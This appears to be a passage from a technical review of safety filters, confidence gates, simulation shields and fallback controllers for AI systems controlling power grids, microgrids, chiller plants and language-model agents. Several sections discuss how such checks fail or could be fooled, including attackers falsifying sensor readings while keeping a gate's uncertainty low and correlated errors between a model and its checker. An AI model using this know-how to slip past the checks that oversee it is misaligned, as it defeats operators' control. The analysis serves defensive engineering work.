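This calibration links the threshold to poor performance, which improves on thresholds that researchers picked by looking at typical scores. But it considers only missed bad states. A threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the bad states may also send many sound actions to the fallback, and the rule does not limit how many. The calibration also has to be repeated for each trained ensemble, since raw scores are not comparable between ensembles. This is probably because the training rewards critics for disagreeing, to stop them from all settling on the same prediction.

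### How to read a fallback rate of 75.8 percent

Zhang tested the gate on episodes not used for calibration. The constraint-cost gap in the table is the learned controller's violation cost minus the reference's, in the cases where the learned controller did badly.

| Miss tolerance | Episodes with fallback | Constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8 percent | 94.0 percent |
| 0.20 | 61.5 percent | 88.0 percent |

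The lower tolerance increases fallback by 14.3 percentage points and reduces the remaining gap from 12 to 6 percent. It also removes 90.7 percent of the gap in reward.

A gate that handed over 75.8 percent of episodes at random would be expected to remove at most 75.8 percent of the gap. Zhang's gate removed 94.0 percent by handing over the same share, so its uncertainty scores contained useful information. At a tolerance of 0.20, its advantage over random choice was larger, at 26.5 percentage points. In both cases, the gate still handed most episodes to the fallback.

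These rates don't show how often the fallback would run in everyday operation, because Zhang does not give the mix of familiar and unfamiliar episodes behind them. A related test that varied the share of handovers used only unfamiliar episodes. The study's detection results allow a rough guess. A threshold that caught 95 percent of unfamiliar episodes also flagged about 6 percent of familiar ones. If one day in 20 were unfamiliar, that threshold would trigger the fallback on about 10 percent of days, more than half of them familiar. But the calibrated thresholds may be stricter or looser than this one, so the everyday rate is still unknown.

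### Unfamiliar episodes and harmful ones

Zhang compared the gate's uncertainty score with four simpler detectors, which measure how far a new situation lies from the training data. The comparison used a standard measure of detection, the chance that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. The gate's result was 0.979 with five critics, 0.971 with seven and 0.986 with eleven, while the simpler detectors ranged from 0.967 to 0.977. Three of the four simpler detectors did better than the gate with seven critics. An operator who only wants an alarm for unfamiliar conditions therefore gains little from an ensemble of critics.

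The critics distinguished harmful episodes from harmless ones better than the simpler detectors did. The critics' uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the extra cost of violations. For the simpler detectors, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11. This makes sense because the critics' uncertainty reflects how much their predictions of an action's consequences differ, while the other detectors measure only whether the situation is new. A sunny day with an unusual pattern of demand may be new without being difficult.

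With a correlation of 0.46, the score still misranks many episodes. If the scores and the extra costs followed a joint normal distribution, about 42 percent of the episodes in the most uncertain fifth would also be in the most costly fifth, compared with 20 percent by chance. The score can help an operator decide which episodes to examine first, but it is too imprecise to be the only protection against a dangerous action.

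Zhang also simulated attackers who falsified sensor readings. On the smaller network, uncertainty generally rose as the attack progressed, especially when the attacker knew the model's internals. These attackers tried to make the controller perform badly but didn't try to keep its uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the gate could try to do both, and this test doesn't show whether the gate would detect such an attack. The fallback optimizer would also need correct readings, because a false voltage would lead it to solve the wrong problem.

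### What the learned controller adds

In Zhang's unfamiliar episodes, violations fell consistently as the optimizer took over more often. Using the optimizer every time would apparently have been safest in those episodes, so the case for the learned controller depends on its performance in ordinary operation.

The evidence there is incomplete. A planner that optimized the schedule offline had no violations and an average reward of −16.53. Across three penalty settings, the learned controller's best average was −17.58, about 6 percent worse, with small violations. The planner is a demanding benchmark if it knew the day's demand in advance, since a controller in operation would not. The fallback is a more realistic comparison, but Zhang does not report its cost on ordinary days or how long it takes to find an action.

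The learned controller could lower costs because it trains on whole days and can learn to charge a battery before the price rises, whereas the fallback minimizes only the present hour's cost. Its speed hardly matters when decisions are an hour apart, since even an optimizer that needed several minutes would finish in time. Running the fallback alone through the same ordinary days would show whether the learned controller saves enough to justify the gate, the calibration and the remaining violations.

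### A shield that simulates each action

Grid2Op is a simulator and benchmark for controlling transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power over long distances. Malik (2026) used it to test a verification layer in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. Before each action, a shield simulates the grid one step ahead and calculates each line's loading as a fraction of its limit. If any line would exceed the permitted loading, the shield blocks the action and leaves the grid as it is.

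Malik compared two kinds of learned controller. The flat controller chooses grid actions directly. The hierarchical controller chooses from a short list of actions, either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. Disconnecting a line can help by sending power along other routes. Both controllers trained on a small 14-bus grid. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

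| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | flat | 164.3 | 0.92 | none possible |
| | flat with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| | random actions with safety filter | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Small grid, line outage | flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | none possible |
| | flat with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
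| | hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | flat | 200.0 | 0.88 | none possible |
| | shield without hierarchy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | hierarchical | 200.0 | 0.98 | none possible |
| | hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield roughly tripled the flat controller's survival time. But average peak loading was still 14 percent above the limit, even though Malik presents the shield as enforcing that limit whatever the controller does. The shield can block a bad action, but when a line has just failed, doing nothing may leave another line overloaded. The tank in the earlier example overflowed for the same reason, because rejecting a new command left the valve open.

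The one-step forecast probably explains why random actions lasted only about half an episode even with the safety filter. Disconnecting a line may keep every loading below the limit at the next step but leave too little spare capacity for a later rise in demand. After several such steps, no safe action may remain.

The hierarchical controller with the shield survived the full 200 steps in all 20 outage episodes. Since the shield intervened only once in every four episodes, this result is probably due mostly to the controller. Malik does not report how the controller performed in this test without the shield, or how long the grid would have lasted without any action. With only 20 episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

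Every variant survived on the larger grid, including the flat controller without a shield, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents collapse. The shield lowered the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the flat controller reached 0.88 without one. Vetoes of the hierarchical controller's actions rose from 0.25 to 12.4 per episode, so that controller was evidently less suited to the new grid, even though it survived. Operators could use a rising veto count as a simple warning of distribution shift.

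The preprint's numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. It gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses requires at least 117 lines. The loading limit is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. A drafting note about missing figures also remains in the text.

### A switch about three steps before the limit

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved that a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery can recover after a veto. Malik's shield has no such proof for its much larger grid. They tested their architecture on RTDS, which simulates detailed models of power systems in real time. A neural network controlled the output voltage of the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts.

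The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage as the power flow changes. The team found a barrier certificate h for it, so they knew it could keep the voltage within limits whenever h was above zero. They then needed a rule for switching to it in time.

The decision module had to choose every 3.2 milliseconds, and calculating all the states that the microgrid could reach in that time is slow. Instead, the module estimates h one period ahead from its present value and its rates of change, a method known as a Taylor approximation. The team calculated in advance a bound λ on the error of this estimate. The fallback takes over if

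estimated h − λ ≤ 0

For example, suppose h is 0.30, the neural network's command would lower it by 0.20 in one period, and λ is 0.05. Subtracting both from h leaves 0.05, so the neural network stays in control. One period later, h is 0.10. Another command with the same effect would lower it to −0.10, so the fallback takes over while h is still positive.

The bound λ holds only within a stated range of voltages and currents, so the module also switches if the system could leave this range within one period. Both tests are quick because they mainly involve evaluating polynomials. The certificates had between 41 and 92 terms, depending on which power sources were connected.

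To measure how early the fallback takes over, the team used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over at 492.1 volts on average, about three periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit. The rule therefore let the neural network operate over most of the permitted range.

The fallback also rarely had to intervene. With only the solar panels connected, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, while the droop controller that served as its fallback took 102.3. The network was faster in the other two configurations too, and the fallback never took over during these comparisons. The learned controller thus did better than its fallback in ordinary operation, which Zhang's study did not show.

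The attack tests searched near normal starting states for ones that would lead the neural network to make a dangerous mistake. From 100,000 starting states, the search found eight such states for the first configuration, six for the second and five for the third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural network ran alone, but none did when the decision module could switch control away from it. In the runs with switching, the neural network regained control after a few periods.

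The team also retrained the neural network on its mistakes while the fallback was running. When the rule for returning control was strict, which kept the fallback running longer, the retrained network no longer failed from any of the 19 states. With the least strict rule, it still failed from some of them. Returning control to the AI quickly meant the fallback ran for less of the time, but it left less data for correcting the fault.

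In these tests the decision module knew the true state of the microgrid. The tests didn't cover an attacker who falsifies the measurements that reach both the neural network and the module, which would violate an assumption of the proof.

The computers were arranged like a cloud-based AI with an on-site check. The neural network ran on a PC off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each command arrived one period late. The decision module ran inside the simulator and compared each arriving command with the current state. A check on the PC alone would have approved commands based on an outdated state.

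The proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid, which the team compared with the simulator. The voltages in the two differed by 0.04 to 0.12 percent on average and by at most 0.21 percent. These differences are smaller than the 0.46 percent gap between the average switching voltage and the limit. However, λ covers only the error of the Taylor approximation, not errors in the model itself, so the proof doesn't strictly extend to the simulator or to a real microgrid.

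### When more operators use AI

Each of these filters protects a system with one controller, but many companies make decisions on a real grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing game-theory model of a grid to simulate what happens as more of these companies adopt AI. It is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

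In this model, generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators (companies that manage the demand of many customers) choose how much to consume. All of them lose if supply and demand don't match. These operators take turns in random order. An operator usually picks the action with the best payoff for itself, but occasionally picks a poor one. Operators without AI consider only actions close to their current one, while those with AI consider every possible action.

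The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each level of adoption. With one or three AI users of each type, overall welfare rose towards its maximum, near zero, and stayed there, rising faster with three. With six, ten or twelve of each type, more and more runs fell towards a second stable level at about −4.5 million. In the original version of the model, where every operator could consider every action, no run that reached this level recovered.

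Large mistakes caused the decline. When an operator without AI makes a poor choice, the change is small and the next operator can usually compensate. An operator with AI can make a poor choice that is far from its current action, and the next operator may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong type, has reached its own limits, or also makes a mistake.

Tapia and colleagues found that the operators without AI seemed to stabilise the system because they moved in small steps. The research organisation RAND, which published their working paper, later gave a different explanation in a summary for general readers. It said that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the unexpected moves of those with it. The model does not include this difficulty.

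The decline came from combining a wide choice of actions with occasional mistakes, both of which the researchers assumed. An AI that seldom made large mistakes might not have this effect. The team also tested more frequent turns, more reliable communication and a stronger tendency to choose the best action, but none of these other possible advantages of AI caused the decline. The model has no power lines that can overload, and the team could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study on which they based it.

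When the team limited AI users to actions near their current one, the decline disappeared. Welfare settled at about −970,000, much better than −4.5 million but much worse than the −15,000 or so that the system reached with one unrestricted AI user of each type. A verification layer can easily enforce a limit on the size of each change. These figures suggest that such a limit can prevent a large loss but considerably reduces performance, although Tapia and colleagues note that a somewhat wider limit might do better.

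### Why one operator's check misses the problem

Suppose a generator can produce between 0 and 50 MW, and its AI cuts production from 50 to 10 MW. The action is within the generator's limits, so it passes a check on those limits. The grid is now 40 MW short. If the other generators take turns and each can add 5 MW at a time, they need eight turns to close the gap, provided none of them makes a mistake. The safety of the first action depends on what the other generators can do, which the check doesn't cover.

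Actions that are each safe alone can also be harmful together. Suppose a line carries 80 MW and can carry 100. Two companies use AI to manage demand, and when the price falls, both systems recommend drawing another 15 MW through the line. Each company's check predicts a flow of 95 MW and approves the action, but the actual flow is 110 MW. A stricter confidence gate wouldn't help, because each model can accurately predict the effect of its own company's action. If both companies bought their AI from the same supplier, the two systems would be more likely to react to the same price at the same time.

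The network operator could reserve 10 MW of the spare capacity for each company. Each check would then use a limit that is safe whatever the other company does, but neither company could use the other's share when it was idle. Alternatively, the operator could check both companies' actions together before either company acts. This would use the line more fully, but the companies would have to disclose their plans and wait for approval.

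### Errors that the checker and the simulator share

Malik's shield forecasts the effect of each action with the same simulator that then carries out the action. The physics in the forecast is therefore exactly right, which it never is on a real grid. Suppose the shield predicts a loading of 0.97 and the limit is 0.98. If the model underestimates loadings by 5 percent, the line will reach about 1.02. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast approximate model in place of the simulator, but the experiments don't show how the shield performs with one.

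Zhang's study has a similar weakness. The learned controller trains on the simulated network, the calibration takes its bad states from the same simulation, and the fallback optimizes a simplified version of it. If the simulation has the wrong resistance for a cable, the error affects all three and the final test. Su and colleagues warn that a controller can satisfy its constraints in theory and still violate them on a real system because the real system differs from the simulation. Damare and colleagues went further than the other two by deriving their switching rule from one model and testing it on another, but they built the first model partly from the second, so the two could share mistakes.

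Faults that nobody modelled are harder to deal with. Zhang chose the unusual episodes, so they were new only to the controller. They changed the demand, sunshine, prices and sensor readings, but left the network itself intact. The paper's introduction lists ageing cables and transformers among the anomalies that a gate should detect, yet none of the test scenarios includes them. Malik did include line outages, but the shield's forecast took each one into account. In a real outage, a faulty sensor might report that the line is still in service, and the shield would then make its forecast as if the line were still connected.

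More simulations don't solve this, because they cover only the kinds of fault the simulator can produce. A failure in a simulator is stronger evidence than a success. If a shield lets lines exceed their limits even when its forecasts contain no model error, we have little reason to expect it to do better on a real grid.

Researchers could make the successes more informative by giving the checker a deliberately faulty copy of the network. They could, for instance, set the resistance of every line 10 percent too low in the copy, or show a switch as closed when it is open in the simulator. Similarly, CrowdStrike's validator approved a faulty update because it relied on a wrong description of the software. By gradually increasing the errors, researchers could find out how wrong the checker's model can be before the checker starts approving harmful actions. An engineer could then compare that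 figure with how well the operator knows the real network.

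## Experiments with language models that propose the actions

Unlike the learned controllers in the simulation studies, which work with numbers, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) works with text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of what came before. In a plant, it can write a command, such as "set heater 1 to 0.25 W", or a request to run a tool (a separate program such as a simulator). The model doesn't have to predict what the command will do. If it does predict a temperature, the figure comes without an error bar, so a confidence gate has no standard deviation to compare with a threshold.

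The figure can also be badly wrong. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) had three recent models calculate the power flows in standard test networks. Without a solver, a program that calculates flows and voltages from the laws of physics, GPT-5.5's line flows were off by an average of 3 MW on a 14-bus network and 99 MW on a 118-bus one. On a 57-bus network, the models' voltage errors averaged 9 or 10 percent of the nominal value, about the width of the whole permitted range of 95 to 105 percent. When the models could call a solver and pass on its results, the errors almost vanished. The models write equally fluently in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from the wording whether the numbers came from a solver.

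### Propose, check, try again

Most experiments therefore put the model in a loop with a separate check:

1. A program describes the plant's state, the goal and the permitted actions to the model.
2. The model replies with an action in a fixed format.
3. Ordinary code checks that the reply is readable and the action is on the permitted list.
4. A simulator or solver tries the action on a copy of the plant and looks for broken limits.
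5. If it finds any, the program sends them back to the model and asks for another action.
6. After a set number of attempts, or a set time, a fallback controller takes over.

The third step matters because a language model can return something that isn't an action. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) replaces an unusable choice with the candidate plan that has the best fixed score. The score adds points for restored supply and subtracts points for voltage and line violations. That plan must still pass a power-flow check.

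Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, tested an early version on a small laboratory heater that had to switch off above 27°C and on again below 25°C. One language model chose on or off, a second checked the choice against the rule, and a third revised any choice that failed. The test used no simulator. In 40 minutes, GPT-3.5 made 423 decisions and got 254 right the first time. Checking and revising corrected 107 of the other 169, which raised the success rate from 60 to 85 percent. GPT-4o was right on 552 of 554 first attempts, which left only two to correct.

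The printed counts for GPT-4o mini don't add up, but they match the printed percentages exactly if the total is 349 instead of 394 and two rows are swapped. If so, the loop corrected 61 of 96 wrong choices, or 64 percent, almost the same share as for GPT-3.5.

A model could make mostly correct decisions and still control the temperature poorly. GPT-4's decisions were right 94 percent of the time before any correction, but each took about 19 seconds, during which the heater kept following the previous command. The temperature was outside the range for 1,337 of the 2,400 seconds with GPT-4, compared with 931 with GPT-4o mini.

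A year later, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave models maps of a plant's operating states and asked for a route from a fault state back to normal operation. A simulation step checked every move against the map, and the model had up to five retries. The tables cover 200 maps, 20 at each of ten sizes, although the abstract gives a total of 180. With retries, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 93 to 100 percent, and GPT-4o mini's from 84 to 100. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, improved only from 53 to 61 percent. On the largest maps, Llama used 3.6 retries on average and took 37 seconds per case, and its success rate rose from 25 to 30 percent.

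Most retries repeated a route that the model had already tried, although the prompt told it to avoid those. A retry loop helps models that can use error messages, but those models needed it least. Standard route-finding code would have solved every map exactly, so the test measures what language models can do but doesn't show that a plant needs a language model for this job.

### Simulated grids and a chemical plant

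In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) tested six models on clearing faults in simulated networks of up to 69 buses. One scenario had 29 violations. The models could operate switches, use batteries or cut some customers' power. The system tested each plan on a copy of the network with a power-flow solver and undid the plan if it brought no improvement. Four models cleared every fault, the fastest in under 6 seconds on average and the two largest in over 16. The two smallest cleared 63 and 44 percent.

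All six models' proposals went through the same check, so these differences come from the quality of the proposals. GPT-4.1 nano scored lowest. It hardly ever cut customers' power, though that may have been the only remedy for some faults.

The solver that approved the plans also determined the final score, so the test could not reveal a false acceptance. The model was allowed to add a battery at a bus of its choice, which is instant in a simulator but not on a real network. The printed algorithm specifies no fallback controller, and if attempts run out, it returns the network as the last plan left it.

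*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system that answers engineers' questions about a grid and sends no commands. Every number in its answers must come from a solver. All six models tested found the cheapest way to run a 118-bus network every time. The models then had to identify the five lines whose failure would cause the most trouble. Five models listed the same lines and a worst overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini listed a slightly different set and an overload of 165 percent. The model chooses what the solver calculates, and GPT-5 Mini evidently chose a different calculation from the others. There was no reference answer, so it isn't clear which result is right.

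In a more worrying sample session, GridMind reported a solution in which generators produced 3,868 MW while customers used 4,242 MW, which is impossible unless one of the totals is wrong. The automatic quality check scored the solution 7.2 out of 10. GridMind's answer listed no voltage or line limit violations, though it did include a warning about the missing 374 MW and suggest causes. An engineer would read that warning, but a control system that checked only whether the solver had finished would miss it.

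Rojas and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a language model with and without a solver. They tested GridDebugAgent, which uses GPT-4o, on 39 scenarios, mostly faults, in networks of 14, 30 and 57 buses. The full system repaired 17 scenarios completely, while GPT-4o alone repaired 3. Violations fell from 497 to 237 with the solver and to 475 without it. But GPT-4o alone had one attempt and no simulation results, while the full system could query the network, test actions and try again for up to 50 rounds. The difference therefore reflects better information and more attempts as well as the solver's checks. The full system did not fully repair the other 22 scenarios, so on a real grid it would have needed its fallback in more than half of the scenarios.

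| Test | Model | Cases | First proposals rejected | Success without the loop | Success with the loop | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater switching | GPT-3.5 | 423 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 85 percent | 6 s per decision |
| Recovery routes | GPT-4o mini | 200 | 16 percent | 84 percent | 100 percent | 2 to 3 s |
| Grid-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not tested | 100 percent | under 6 s |
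| GridMind, cheapest operation | six models | 5 timed runs per model | not reported | not tested | 100 percent | varies by model |
| GridDebugAgent | GPT-4o | 39 | not reported | 8 percent | 44 percent | not reported |

None of the three grid studies reports how many proposals its check rejected, and none ran the full system with only the veto switched off. An operator therefore can't tell whether a system succeeds because the model proposes good actions or because the check rejects the bad ones.

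*OperAItor* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, on a simulated chemical plant. Its baseline checked only whether a command was executable. One alternative simulated each action 30 minutes ahead, and another applied rules about authority, evidence, hazards and operating procedures. With GPT-5 nano, both led to fewer plant stops than the baseline. However, the 30-minute simulation used a matched copy of the plant, and the process was paused while the model and the checks ran.

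### What retries cost

A real plant keeps running while a model chooses an action. Vyas and Mercangöz's 2025 study also had models control two heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, with commands meant to run for 30 seconds. On the hardware, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so the readings no longer matched the model's expected values, which led to still more retries. In simulation, where the plant paused during each decision, the average was 12 seconds.

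A PID controller, the standard device that corrects a setting according to the current error, its accumulation and its rate of change, did better than GPT-3.5. Its average error on the hardware was 0.76°C, compared with 1.03°C for GPT-3.5, and in simulation the figures were 0.21 and 0.62. When a model ran out of attempts, the system applied the best action so far instead of handing over to a fallback. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design by the same group that checks actions with fixed rules and hands control to a safety system if no acceptable plan appears in time.

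Rojas and colleagues measured a delay of about half a minute in a system that uses a language model to schedule electric-car charging. The solver alone produced the same schedules in less than a second, so the only benefit of the extra time was that the system could take requests in plain language. Half a minute is acceptable for a cooling plant that acts every five minutes, but a language model is far too slow to take part in each decision for the microgrid that had to choose a controller every 3.2 milliseconds.

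Retries, like a wider search, give a flawed check more chances to miss a harmful action. Suppose a check misses 1 percent of harmful actions and the model proposes six different ones in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that one gets through is 5.9 percent. The error messages may make this worse, since they steer the model away from violations the check can detect and towards those it can't. Operators should measure a check's miss rate over the whole loop as well as per action.

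### Confidence signals and thresholds

Three measures could substitute for the missing error bar: the confidence that the language model states in words, the agreement among its answers when it is asked the same question several times, and the probabilities that it assigned to its tokens. The heater and grid experiments did not test any of these as a predictor of errors, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

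A model's stated confidence is the worst signal for gating its actions. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Suppose such a model proposes 1,000 actions, 160 of them wrong, and outputs at least 95 percent confidence for 92 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. A gate set at 95 percent would block 13 wrong actions and 67 right ones. Of the 920 that passed, 16 percent would be wrong, the same share as without the gate.

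Token probabilities did substantially better than stated confidence in the same line of work. The useful measure was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on models that operate computer screens, likewise notes that token probabilities and agreement often track performance better than stated confidence. Both can require calibration for the task, and some commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities.

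Even a well-behaved token probability measures only how likely a model is to write a particular token. If a model gives 97 percent to "44" in "set the chiller to 44°F", it would nearly always write 44 at that point. That is not the chance that the water stays below its limit. *Certainty robustness* (2026) warns that a high token probability reflects what sounds plausible. An operator therefore can't put the 97 percent into the cost formula that gave a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

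Agreement between repeated answers is a poor check when a model makes the same mistake consistently. If a certain fault leads a model to pick the wrong valve 60 percent of the time, five independent answers will all name that valve in 8 percent of cases, so requiring unanimity catches most of these errors. If the model picks the wrong valve 95 percent of the time, all five answers will name it in 77 percent of cases. Vyas and Mercangöz ran their 2025 models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model take the most probable token each time. That setting makes sense for control, but it means repeated answers will almost always agree.

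A solver's verdicts could help calibrate these signals, because each one labels a proposal as right or wrong. But the solver would reject the wrong proposals anyway, so a confidence signal is more useful for errors the solver can't detect, such as a misread request. People would have to label those errors. For predicted effects, it makes more sense to have an ensemble predict what the language model's proposed setpoint would do and apply the gate to that prediction.

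### A second language model as the checker

Asking another language model to review the action is easy, but the two models are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong option. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a more accurate checker may also be more likely to share the proposer's mistakes.

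*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a legal exam. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions, or about 1 in 60. If their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only 1 question in 32,768, even if each model were wrong half the time.

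Exam questions are very different from control decisions, and checking an action against a written limit may be easier than finding a good action. In the first heater test, the loop corrected many of GPT-3.5's choices. But that study gives no separate count of the wrong choices its checker accepted, which is the number that matters for judging a verification layer. Until someone measures it for a particular pair of models on a particular plant, an operator should treat the second model as a reviewer that may catch some mistakes, and shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

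A language model is the wrong tool for enforcing a limit on a command. In the two-heater test, one of the checking model's prompts gave the limit on heater output as 30, with no unit, while the operator's prompt gave it as 0.3 watts. The 30 may have meant 30 percent of a one-watt maximum. The checking model also had only to repeat a validation tool's result, so using the model added a chance of error and no benefit. One line of code can compare the command with the 0.3-watt limit and block it if it is higher.

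A deterministic solver is a better second layer because it always returns the same result for the same input, and engineers can test it against known cases. It fails when its data or equations are wrong, but persuasive wording has no effect on it. Its errors are therefore less likely to coincide with a language model's, unless both rely on the same faulty sensor.

That advantage disappears if the language model also prepares the solver's input. A model that misreads which line is out of service can give the solver the wrong network, and the solver's result will then be correct only for that network. The checking program should take the plant's state from the control system and the limits from a file that engineers maintain, and accept only the proposed action from the model. The site then needs to repeat the check with fresh measurements, because after several retries the readings used for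 the first approval may be more than a minute old.

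## Field trials and plants in operation

Far less evidence comes from real plants than from simulators. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that deployment evidence "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication". Luo and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, give an unusually full account of filters used on real equipment. They let a learned controller run the chiller plants at two sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

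### How the chiller controller chose an action

The controller decided 12 settings together, including chiller temperatures, water flows and the number of pumps. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It generated candidate actions. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, has about 10 million combinations. The controller built them up one setting at a time and dropped any that broke one of 59 action constraints, which left at most about 100,000. It tried more values near the current setting than far from it.
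2. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's average power use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
3. The controller removed every candidate whose predicted measurement, plus one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, broke a limit.
4. It picked one of the remaining candidates by predicted energy use.
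5. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the command and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

Step 3 is the margin rule with α = 1. Steps 1 and 5 are checks against stated limits, one by the AI's own software and one on site.

The scoring in step 4 follows DeepMind's patent, with k = 1. In 95 percent of decisions, the controller exploits what it has learned by adding the standard deviation to the predicted power and choosing the action with the lowest score. In the other 5 percent, it explores by subtracting the standard deviation and choosing an action at random, with better odds for lower scores. The example below uses invented numbers to show this scoring combined with the temperature filter, for a limit of 45°F.

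| Candidate | Highest temperature, mean + deviation | Power, mean and deviation | Score when exploiting | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 + 0.3 = 44.3°F | 400 kW, 5 kW | 405 | 395 |
| B | 44.2 + 0.4 = 44.6°F | 395 kW, 15 kW | 410 | 380 |
| C | 44.6 + 0.6 = 45.2°F | 370 kW, 10 kW | removed | removed |

The controller chooses A when exploiting. When exploring, it is more likely to choose B than A, by a factor of 1.16 with the published settings and scores in kilowatts. Candidate C would save the most power, but the temperature filter removes it before either mode can choose it.

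A margin of one standard deviation is thin, since it allows up to a 16 percent chance of breaking a limit if errors are normally distributed. A threshold based on costs would have needed a price for each violation, and Luo and colleagues found these prices very hard to get, even though the sites could tolerate small violations. They also retrained the ensemble every day. Zhang's power-network study found that uncertainty scores from separately trained ensembles are not comparable, so the same α may have meant a wider margin on some days than on others.

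This procedure did not make the important decision of how many chillers to run. Because a chiller could not be switched more than once in two hours, that decision required a two-hour forecast, and the ensemble predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Hand-written rules based on expert advice and past data made the decision instead, so the measured savings came from both those rules and the learned model.

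### Savings and violations on alternate days

Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional controller. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's choices. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the two controllers only within each group. This design is much stronger than Google's comparison of its data centres with their own past performance, because weather and demand affected both controllers about equally.

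The AI saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average plant. Some of the savings came from colder water in the loop that carries heat to the cooling towers. The towers used more power to cool the water, but the chillers used less, and the total fell.

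At the site with a breakdown by weather and load, savings were highest in cool weather with a low load. In hot weather with a high load, the AI still did better than the conventional controller, but by less, probably because there are fewer options when machines run near full capacity. Those hours also have the least spare cooling to correct a mistake.

Luo and colleagues chart violations of the observation constraints for one of the two sites. The AI stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight at first that both controllers broke them. The comparison is reassuring about the AI relative to the controller it replaced, but it provides little evidence of how well the filter predicted violations. We would need to know what share of the actions that passed the filter then broke a limit.

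### When no action survived the filters

At some steps the filters removed every candidate, which the team traced to conflicting constraints. In a hypothetical case, a chiller's setpoint is 47°F and one rule allows it to change by at most 1°F per step. A manager then adds a rule that the setpoint must be 45°F or lower. Each rule is sensible, but no setpoint satisfies both, because the first rule allows only 46 to 48°F.

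Such conflicts are hard to spot by reading the list. Some limits depended on values the facility managers had chosen, and one temperature limit was a nested formula containing six other quantities.

When constraints rule out every candidate action, the problem is noticed because the controller has nothing to send. A constraint that blocks only the best actions is harder to find, because the controller takes the next best and the plant keeps running with smaller savings. Luo and colleagues found several such constraints by regularly comparing the AI's decisions with the conventional controller's. The conventional controller had taken actions that the AI would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

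This method finds only the blocked actions that the old controller uses, so a needless limit on a new kind of action would stay in place. Relaxing a limit based on this evidence also carries some risk, because a conventional controller might use a setting harmlessly for ten minutes a week, while an optimizer could hold it all summer if it saves energy.

Engineers could catch outright conflicts earlier by testing each new limit on recorded plant states before it takes effect. If the limits rule out every candidate action in some of last month's states, the new limit conflicts with an old one. The same test would show which limits rule out nearly every action, and engineers should at least ask the person who wrote them about these.

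### Models that ignored the settings and sensors that drifted

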